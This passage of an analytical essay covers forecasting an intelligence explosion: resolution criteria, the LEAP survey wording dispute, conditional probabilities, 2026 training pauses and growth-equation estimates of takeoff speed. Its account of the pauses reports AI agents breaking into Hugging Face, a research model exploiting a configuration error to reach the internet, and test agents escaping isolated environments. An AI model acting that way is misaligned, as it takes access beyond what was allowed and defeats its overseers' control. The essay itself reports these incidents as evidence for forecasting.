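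Suppose three panelists must agree for a question to resolve, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of the others. All three will be right 72.9% of the time and all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time, so they will split 27% of the time. If the case is less clear and each has only a 70% chance, they will split 63% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes wrong verdicts rare, but most of the cases it leaves unresolved are hard ones. Forecasters' track records would then be based on the clear cases, which would probably not include a disputed intelligence explosion.

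### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes a question that its own panelists are supposed to settle in a later vote. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, ranging from AI as a useful assistant to AI that compresses years of research into days and weeks, which is close to an intelligence explosion. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute's report first presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

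*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how far an expected share of votes can differ from a probability. In a slightly adapted version of its example, an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, they expect 86% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it isn't, they still expect 20% to choose it, because some panelists will judge differently. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%.

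That is the best answer if the institute scores the squared error, as titotal reports it does. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 20%, because the lower vote is more likely. The expert could therefore answer 35% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule, while their actual probability is 23%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If all the experts had these expectations of the panel and answered the question literally, their average of 23% would imply only about a 4.5% chance of rapid progress, since (23 − 20) ÷ (86 − 20) ≈ 0.045. If they instead expected votes of 60% and 10%, the same average would imply 26%. Nobody can recover the probability from the average without knowing what the experts expected of the panel.

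A footnote in the report described a third question, the probability that panelists would choose a given scenario. If the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it isn't, the same expert, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, should answer 36% (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). titotal argues that if the institute's own researchers mixed up the three questions, many respondents probably did too. The scenario descriptions were three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

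Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with spotting the mistake, had two other objections. The first was that the report had left out the words "best matching", although a scenario can be the closest of three without being close. The second was that the slow scenario was ambitious for a lower bound. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the scenario's robots can be slow and need occasional help. A co-author replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

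The institute also defended its use of a vote, arguing that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so researchers could never score a direct question but could count votes. Ezra Karger, of the institute, added that asking respondents to predict the group's answer separates a stubborn respondent's own view from what they expect their peers to say. But as titotal replied, one question can't fully separate them, because someone who expects the panel to be reliable and gives rapid progress a 50% chance can give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

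The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected one question out of 18, and titotal doesn't think it invalidates the rest of the report. The new wording matches the question, but it is still unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for a forecast of the vote. Only the forecast of the vote can be scored, but comparing the two answers would show how much each expert trusts the panel's judgment. LEAP's monthly surveys were planned to run only through 2028, so the institute may have to reconvene the panel to hold the vote.

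### Why the start is harder to judge than the end

A question can ask about the onset of an intelligence explosion, when progress begins to speed up further progress, or its completion, when years' worth of advances have happened. Completion is easier to judge. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that people can settle even a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. That is more likely after ten years' worth of progress has happened in a single year than in the first few weeks of the explosion.

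Onset is difficult partly because accelerating growth looks like steady growth at first. Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell them apart. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive one at a time at random intervals. Under steady growth the average interval stays the same. In an explosion each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed percentage. To keep the chance of error at 5% in either case, the observer has to see about

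n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where z is 1.645 and ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate.

In the illustration, software quality initially doubles about every four and a half months. If each improvement is a gain of 10%, the arrival rate rises by 3.8% each time (ℓ ≈ 0.037), and the observer needs about 29 improvements. These take about 11 months on average and make the software about 16 times better than at the start. The model's growth becomes infinite after about 17 months. If each improvement is a gain of 1%, the observer needs about 129 of them, but they take only about six and a half months.

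Li and colleagues stress that their numbers aren't forecasts. Their ideal observer also unrealistically knows the original rate and the size of the possible change, and sees every improvement when it happens. People outside the companies see papers and product releases, often late, so real observers should expect to take longer to detect a change.

The judge also can't recognize the start of an explosion until later, because three months of rapid progress could be the beginning of one or a spurt that fades. The creator of the 2035 market accepts an explosion that "is taking place" but also requires signs that the acceleration is sustained. An explosion that began in November 2034 would probably meet the definition and still lead the market to resolve no. Chan and colleagues want companies to report regularly on automation and the pace of progress, partly to inform such judgments. These reports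 would at least give the judge some evidence.

Asking whether an explosion has been completed solves this by delaying the judgment, but it excludes explosions that start too close to the deadline. Manifold's *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* counts only a period of faster-than-exponential progress that lasts at least five years and ends before 2040. An explosion that began in 2036 would not count, even if it was obvious by 2039.

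### Evidence that arrives late or never

The deadlines for the event and for the evidence should be separate. A question could cover explosions that begin before 2035, for example, and allow evidence published up to the end of 2036. The creator of Manifold's *Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* sensibly plans to consider later measurement projects and companies' retrospective accounts, but a fixed closing date for evidence would tell forecasters how long the judge will wait.

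The wording should also say what happens if the evidence never arrives. Suppose you give a 30% chance to an explosion before the deadline, and a 60% chance that, if one happened, the public would have good evidence of it in time. If missing evidence means no, as in the 2035 market, you should forecast 18%. If missing evidence cancels the question, you should forecast the chance of an explosion given that someone can settle the question. Suppose there is also an 80% chance that, if no explosion happened, the records would clearly show that. With the same beliefs about AI, you should then forecast 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 24%.

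Evidence can also turn out to be wrong. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced. A day later it withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error. A judge who had counted each manuscript as a discovery on the day of release would have had to correct the count. A short waiting period before the verdict would catch errors like this one. Some errors take longer to find, so the question should also state whether the judge can reopen a verdict, and who takes over if the judge has left by then.

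## Does the question ask what is possible or what will happen?

A question can have a clear event, a trusted judge and a closing date for evidence, and still not specify whether it asks what is possible or what will happen. People often merge three questions. Is an intelligence explosion possible in principle? Could it happen by the date if developers pushed as fast as they can? Will it happen by the date, given what companies and governments may do and what accidents may occur? The probabilities normally fall in that order, because an explosion must be possible in principle to happen by the date at full speed, and developers who can't reach it by then at full speed won't reach it at a slower pace. A forecaster could answer 70%, 40% and 25% without contradiction.

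One question in the AI Impacts surveys is about what is possible in principle. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that the argument for an explosion is "broadly correct" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The argument assumes that AI systems do nearly all research and development, so a respondent could accept it and still think this will never happen.

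The same surveys' questions with dates are about feasibility. For each of 39 tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether it would. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents also had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".

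This wording removes only some obstacles. If companies worked at half speed for five years, the best lab might still be several years from HLMI, so HLMI would not be feasible yet. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a voluntary slowdown is a "major negative disruption". The survey's question about automating all occupations did not include the assumption of no such disruption. Grace and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for its much later dates.

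The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI Futures* model, asks what could happen at full speed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The December 2025 version of the model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, leaves out decisions to slow down but allows for slower growth in chip production, investment, recruitment and energy.

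In its pilot, METR asked forecasters what will happen. The formal question, about six years' worth of growth in effective compute within two years, makes no exception for laws, wars or pauses, so forecasters should have allowed for them. Some superforecasters apparently made such allowances on the related questions about extreme events. METR reports that they doubted AI would cause huge changes in energy use or disasters on the scale of COVID-19, partly because they expected people to intervene.

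### Between "could" and "will"

Some of the obstacles are physical or financial, and these can stop an explosion even if everyone wants one. Developers need chips, electricity and investors. METR noted in 2025 that just maintaining the current rate of progress required a pace of investment that might be unsustainable. A war could also cut off the supply of chips.

Others are choices. A company can hold a model back, a government can block its training, and either can require that people stay in charge of the research. That requirement affects some definitions of an explosion much more than others. Jack Clark's forecast, described earlier, was about an AI system *able* to build its successor autonomously. A law against using that ability would not change his answer, as long as the ability could still develop and someone could test for it. The same law would stop the Manifold question about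 three self-improvement cycles from resolving yes, because the cycles have to happen. A question about the speed of progress could still resolve yes if the researchers approving each step kept up with the machines.

### Pauses in 2026

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic set aside the possibility of a self-imposed slowdown, which was then largely hypothetical. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work.

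After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the blocked work case by case and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August it announced a two-week pause in training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold at that point, while smaller runs continued.

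In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. By Thanksgiving OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*.

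Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of the announcement that gives better security and alignment as the reasons. In a comment on that post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it for longer than six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

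Public calls to slow down also became stronger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September.

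But these companies don't want to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He instead proposes a law with several measures to slow development, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

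Meanwhile, forecasts that assume full-speed development moved earlier. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The gap between what could happen and what will happen has therefore widened, because the technology seems closer and the people building it are more willing to hold it back.

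So far, the announced measures account for only a small part of that gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls the same six weeks very substantial, but he is comparing them with the lead that one US company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months.

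A waiting period would matter more, because it would delay the feedback from each model to the next. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that, if this policy stayed in place throughout the takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model, he estimates delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The uncertainty is large, and Lifland argues in the same post for a much longer slowdown, so low figures suit his case.

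Suppose the full-speed probability is 50% by the end of 2028 and is rising by 2 percentage points a month around then. A delay of d months lowers it by about 2d points, so a three-day delay lowers it by 0.2 points, a two-month delay by 4, and a year-long delay by 24. The announced pauses barely change the forecast, but a one-in-four chance of a year-long halt lowers it by 6 points.

These events don't settle how likely a long halt is. The companies' statements make one more likely than it seemed in 2025, but OpenAI restarted within 11 days, and the employees' statement describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

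### How to treat a pause

Someone forecasting whether an explosion is possible in principle can ignore a pause, but its cause and what came to light during it may still be relevant. When OpenAI used AI agents to test its defences during the September pause, the agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and escaped from their isolated test environments. This is modest evidence of what AI systems can do on their own.

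A full-speed forecast made in December 2026 should start from AI as it is now, including any time already lost, and assume no further slowing. A forecast made before the pauses is harder to score, because its condition may have failed. Lifland and colleagues excluded a "substantial" slowdown, and whether a six-week delay counts is a matter of opinion. If it does, their forecast no longer applies and can't be scored. A forecaster could say that the pauses broke the condition if full automation doesn't arrive in 2027, and claim success if it does. To prevent this, the question could define a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as the leading company halting its largest training runs for more than three months in total.

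A forecast of what will happen has to account for the delay, what it suggests about further delays, and how competitors respond. If one company pauses while another is about to reach the same point, the first intelligence explosion anywhere may happen on the same day it would have without the pause.

The effect of a pause also depends on which activity the company paused. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra would affect the answer to a question that requires a commercially available system, but it needn't slow research, since a company can use a model internally without selling it.

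### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Multiplying a conditional forecast by the probability of its condition, as in the earlier example of full automation, is enough only if the event can't happen without the condition. Otherwise the forecaster has to add a second term. For an event E and a condition C,

P(E) = P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C).

Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody imposes a major slowdown, and that the chance of an explosion by 2030 is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The unconditional probability is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 38%. Leaving out the last term gives 35%.

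The phrase "if nobody imposes a slowdown" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a world in which developers push ahead whatever happens, or to the worlds in which nobody happens to slow them down. The probability of an explosion can be very different under the two readings, because people are more likely to intervene when progress is alarming. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, an explosion happens by the deadline unless someone stops it, and there is a 60% chance that someone will. If it is slow, there is no explosion and nobody intervenes. The probability of an explosion is then 50% under the first reading and about 29% (0.2/0.7) under the second.

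| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen by the date at full speed? | 0.5 | 50% |
| Will it happen, given that nobody intervenes? | 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) | 29% |
| Will it happen? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |

All three answers come from the same beliefs. Multiplying the 70% chance that nobody intervenes by the conditional 29% gives the correct unconditional answer, 20%. Multiplying it by the full-speed 50% gives 35%, which is wrong. The AI Futures forecasts are closer to the full-speed kind, so multiplying them by the chance of no slowdown could mislead. The right adjustment depends on how likely a slowdown would be if AI were about to take over its own research. Very rapid progress might leave governments too little time to react, which would make a slowdown less likely.

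### LEAP's question about AGI

The LEAP panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, gives its dates conditionally. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens.

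The AGI system has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to the same summary describes the standard as top human performance, which is stricter. The question is about what will happen, not what is possible, because a system that a company kept to itself would not meet the definition.

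The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. Assuming arrival before 2100, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional chance for each of these years is 80% of the conditional one, because any arrival by then is also an arrival before 2100.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
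| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A Forecasting Research Institute heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date without repeating the condition, so it is easy to misread as a 50% chance by 2050. The experts gave the condition an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the conditional figures of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065 puts that point in 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is also 40%.

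This calculation treats the medians as if one person had given them all, so its result can differ from the median of the experts' own unconditional probabilities. Suppose three experts give 90%, 80% and 30% for AGI before 2100, and 20%, 50% and 90% for its arrival by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%.

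If the experts ranked in the same order on overall and conditional probability, the median would be exactly 40%. People who are confident that AGI will arrive probably also tend to expect it sooner, so 2057 or 2058 may be roughly right. The institute could check by calculating each respondent's unconditional curve and taking the median.

### Chains of conditions

Forecasters often split an intelligence explosion into steps and multiply the probabilities. AI has to automate coding, then learn to choose good research directions, then improve itself faster than research gets harder, all without anyone stopping it. Splitting the forecast this way makes the reasoning visible, but the final number can be badly wrong.

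The most common problem is treating related steps as independent. Suppose four steps each have a 70% chance. Multiplying gives 0.7⁴, or 24%. But suppose all four depend on whether today's methods can produce AI with good research judgment, and there is a 50% chance that they can. If they can, each step has a 95% chance, and if they can't, 45%. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all four is (0.95⁴ + 0.45⁴) ÷ 2, or about 43%. The correct factors to multiply are the chances of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Here they are about 70%, 79%, 86% and 90%, rising because each success makes it more likely that the methods can produce such AI. Forecasters find these conditional chances harder to estimate, because they have to imagine learning that the earlier steps have already happened.

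Leaving out a necessary step makes the answer too high. If the chain above stopped before "nobody stops it", it would give the chance of an explosion at full speed, whatever its author called it. A missing step can also be technical. The AI Futures model doesn't treat shortages of training data separately. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for that reason and partly to allow for mistakes in the model.

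Ignoring other routes to the same outcome makes the answer too low. A chain that runs only through software gives the chance that the software route works. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of superintelligence arriving within three years of automated coding, and that he raised this to 60%. His main reason was that AI could also automate the design and production of chips, and then much of the economy, which might lead to superintelligence even if the software loop stalled. He also thought that companies might shift to research that needs fewer experiments. His adjustment implies that these omitted routes would succeed in about 30% of the cases where the modelled one fails, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60.

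## How long would an explosion take once AI does the research?

Lifland's 60% forecast covers the three years after automated coding. A forecast like that requires an estimate of how fast the loop would run once AI systems do the research. Several recent estimates start from the same equation from growth economics.

### The growth equation

The equation relates progress in a technology to the effort that goes into researching it. Ord traces this kind of model to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software in this form:

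dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is software quality and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, which depends on the number, skill and speed of the researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is below 1 the gain is smaller, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

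Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = E^λ / A^β. More research labour raises the growth rate. If β is positive, past progress lowers it, so with a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as the software improves. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have similarly needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. It is less clear how E responds to gains in capability. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to these gains too, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

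With E proportional to A, the growth rate becomes

g = c A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. This is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r is exactly 1, the software keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, growth fades.

In a period of steady growth, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is 1.4, a doubling of the automated workforce brings 1.4 doublings of the software, and these expand the workforce by another 1.4 doublings, so each round is larger than the last. If r is 0.7, each round is smaller. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is a different number but passes 1 at the same point.)

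### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements alone have recently doubled training efficiency about that often. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6. They round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

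A formula gives the answer without adding up doublings. Since g = c A^(λ−β), its own percentage growth rate is (λ − β) times that of A, which is g. So dg/dt = (λ − β) g², and 1/g falls at a constant speed. If the growth rate starts at g₀, the time until it is k times as high is

t = (1 − 1/k) / ((λ − β) g₀)

A doubling time of 4.5 months means g₀ = ln 2 ÷ 4.5, or 0.154 per month. The table shows how long progress takes to become ten times as fast for three values of λ − β, and the factor by which the software has to improve by then, which is 10^(1/(λ−β)).

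| λ − β | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 15 months | 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 29 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 58 months | 10-billion-fold |

The formula gives 15 months where Chan and colleagues get 17, because the two calculations use the 4.5 months differently. In the formula, 4.5 months is how long the software would take to double if it kept improving at its initial rate. Because the rate rises, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, which implies a slightly slower start.

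The last column matters as much as the middle one. r must eventually drop below 1, because software can't improve forever on a fixed stock of chips. A 370-fold improvement may well be possible before that happens, but a 10-billion-fold improvement is much less plausible. So if λ is only slightly larger than β, the explosion is slower and also more likely to end before it becomes dramatic.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the 15-month case, software makes as much progress as it would in 38 months at the old pace, so on average it goes only about two and a half times as fast. Nearly three years' worth of that progress comes in the last 12 of the 15 months. Less than two months after the period ends, growth in the model becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must take over before then.

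These times also depend on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, although millions of automated researchers would presumably speed up progress on the first day. If progress were already three times as fast when full automation arrived, the next tenfold increase would take 5 months instead of 15.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how long the acceleration takes depends on the difference λ − β, and a history of steady growth shows only the ratio λ/β. If research labour grows at a constant rate n and software at a constant rate g, the equation requires g = (λ/β) n, so any pair of exponents with the same ratio fits equally well. With r at about 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 21 months if λ = 1 and about 42 months if λ = 0.5.

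The λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord describes λ as at most 1, because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate, and Chan and colleagues also list duplication among the forces that slow research. So the 17-month estimate is probably too short for the r they use, unless automated researchers help one another more as their number grows.

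### Where the estimates of r come from

The two exponents are averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used historical data on three subfields of AI research and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with these 90% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability):

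- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals for r extend below 1, so the data are compatible with no explosion. The third still allows a wide range of durations. With β held at 1.01, progress would reach ten times its starting pace in about seven years if r is 1.07, but in less than three months if r is 3.21. At the bottom of the first interval, progress would slow to half its starting pace after about two years.

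There are also reasons to doubt the central estimates, and they don't all point the same way.

One reason estimates of r may be too high is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from, or depended on, more chips. For example, the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they train it with little. A software-driven explosion would have to do without growth in computing power, so r could be lower than it was in the past. This seems to be the most worrying of the possible errors.

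On the other hand, most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from better tools for AI systems to use, so they understate how much the research achieved. They also treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to more researchers. But very many mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one genius can, and if so, gains in capability matter more than these estimates assume.

Counting authors could bias the estimate of r in either direction, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. If their number grew faster than the number of authors in the subfield, research labour grew faster than the author count, and the true r is lower than the estimate. If their number grew more slowly, the true r is higher.

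"Software quality" is also ambiguous. Better software most clearly amounts to having more researchers when it makes AI systems more efficient to run, but the existing estimates use training efficiency. Nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Ord adds that a model in which AI only becomes more efficient to run describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

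Finally, economists have checked equations like this one against growth of a few percent a year, but software that doubles every 4.5 months improves more than sixfold in a year, even before any acceleration. The equation also ignores that some problems have to be solved in order, which matters more with millions of researchers than with thousands.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as everything else in AI. If a company had a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a thousand experiments, most of the researchers would be left waiting. More efficient software might ease this shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but whether it does depends on how large the experiments have to be.

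Suppose a company's chips can run 100 useful tests a month, each using 1% of the computing power of its largest training run. Its researchers then find a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. If the company repeats the old tests, it can now run 200 a month. But it will want to use the discovery to train a better model, one that would have needed twice the computing power under the old methods. If a test has to use 1% of the computing power of that model's training run to be informative, each test uses as much as before, and the company is back to 100 a month.

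According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data in Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that the shortage of chips is less of an obstacle if they don't.

It is unclear which is true. A small test of the transformer would have understated its advantages, which suggests that at least some discoveries need large experiments. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and a bigger research workforce might find better ways to do this. It could also choose projects that need fewer experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question because companies don't publish enough detail about how they divide their spending between human researchers, experiments and running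 AI researchers.

The supply of training data could also be a bottleneck. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and coding by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. The same method should suit AI research, where an AI system can change training code and quickly see whether the change helps. It would work less well in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. An explosion might therefore produce superhuman AI researchers long before it produced AI that is superhuman at everything, which matters for any question about superintelligence.

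### What people still have to do

If research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, the slowest ones limit its overall speed. When people still do 10% of the work at their usual speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the other 90%. If AI takes over half of that 10%, the limit rises to twenty times. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough that research doesn't reach the limit.

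In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion despite such bottlenecks. This is only indirect evidence about a software-driven explosion, because their model lets hardware improve too. There is also little data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

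If the question measures time elapsed since full automation, this objection mainly affects when the window starts. Full automation means no research task still needs a person, so tasks that are hard to automate delay the start instead of lengthening the window. If the window starts earlier, when AI can do all the coding but not all the research, it has to include the time it takes to automate the rest.

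### The time round the loop

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every automated researcher better. But some gains require training a new model, and the main training run can take months. Ord shows that this delay changes the mathematics more than one might expect.

Each trip round the loop is one step in his model. Growth can become infinite by some date only if the gains add up without limit and the steps shrink towards zero fast enough for their total time to be finite. Steps that halve each time, as in Chalmers's example, shrink fast enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so only a finite number of steps fit before any date. Even a process that multiplies its capability by an enormous factor at each step then stays finite at every date. If the steps do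 shorten fast enough, adding a fixed amount at each one is enough to reach infinity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the steps can shrink towards zero. Some loops are already short, since an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But these tools are a small part of what makes AI good at research, and improvements to them alone would soon run out. Making pretraining more efficient takes months, and developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades.

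Nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable, so Ord's result matters to a forecaster mainly because the same delays slow progress well before that point. To see by how much, we can rerun the calculation with λ − β = 0.39 and the same starting pace, but let the workforce improve only at intervals. Within each interval, the software improves at the speed the equation gives for the interval's start.

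| The automated workforce improves | Progress is ten times as fast after | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 15 months | 370-fold |
| Once a month | 21 months | 5,000-fold |
| Every three months | 36 months | 13-million-fold |

Growth still accelerates when the workforce improves every three months, but it takes more than twice as long to reach a tenfold pace as it does in the continuous model, and the software has to improve so much that it would probably run into some limit. In the continuous model, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Three-month training runs could match that only if each new model were many times better than the last. For progress to be ten times as fast as today, each new model would have to be about 100 times better.

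Companies can shorten the intervals by continuing to improve an existing model through post-training, and by training the next model more efficiently so that it reaches a given level sooner. It is unclear how far either can go. The once-a-month row is therefore not a forecast, but some delay of this kind seems more realistic than none. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their loops take, which would help forecasters choose a row.

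He thinks a path with four phases is plausible. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, the steps get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the steps can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually capability levels off as it nears some ceiling. The second and third phases are the explosion in the everyday sense, and it can still be extreme. Even if AI only made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

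Ord also argues that a measured r above 1 can't establish that an explosion is under way, because what happens later depends on returns and step times that nobody has measured yet. For example, a monthly growth rate that keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month never becomes infinite, even though the first few values, 10%, 20% and 30%, look like the start of a run to infinity.

### What fuller models give

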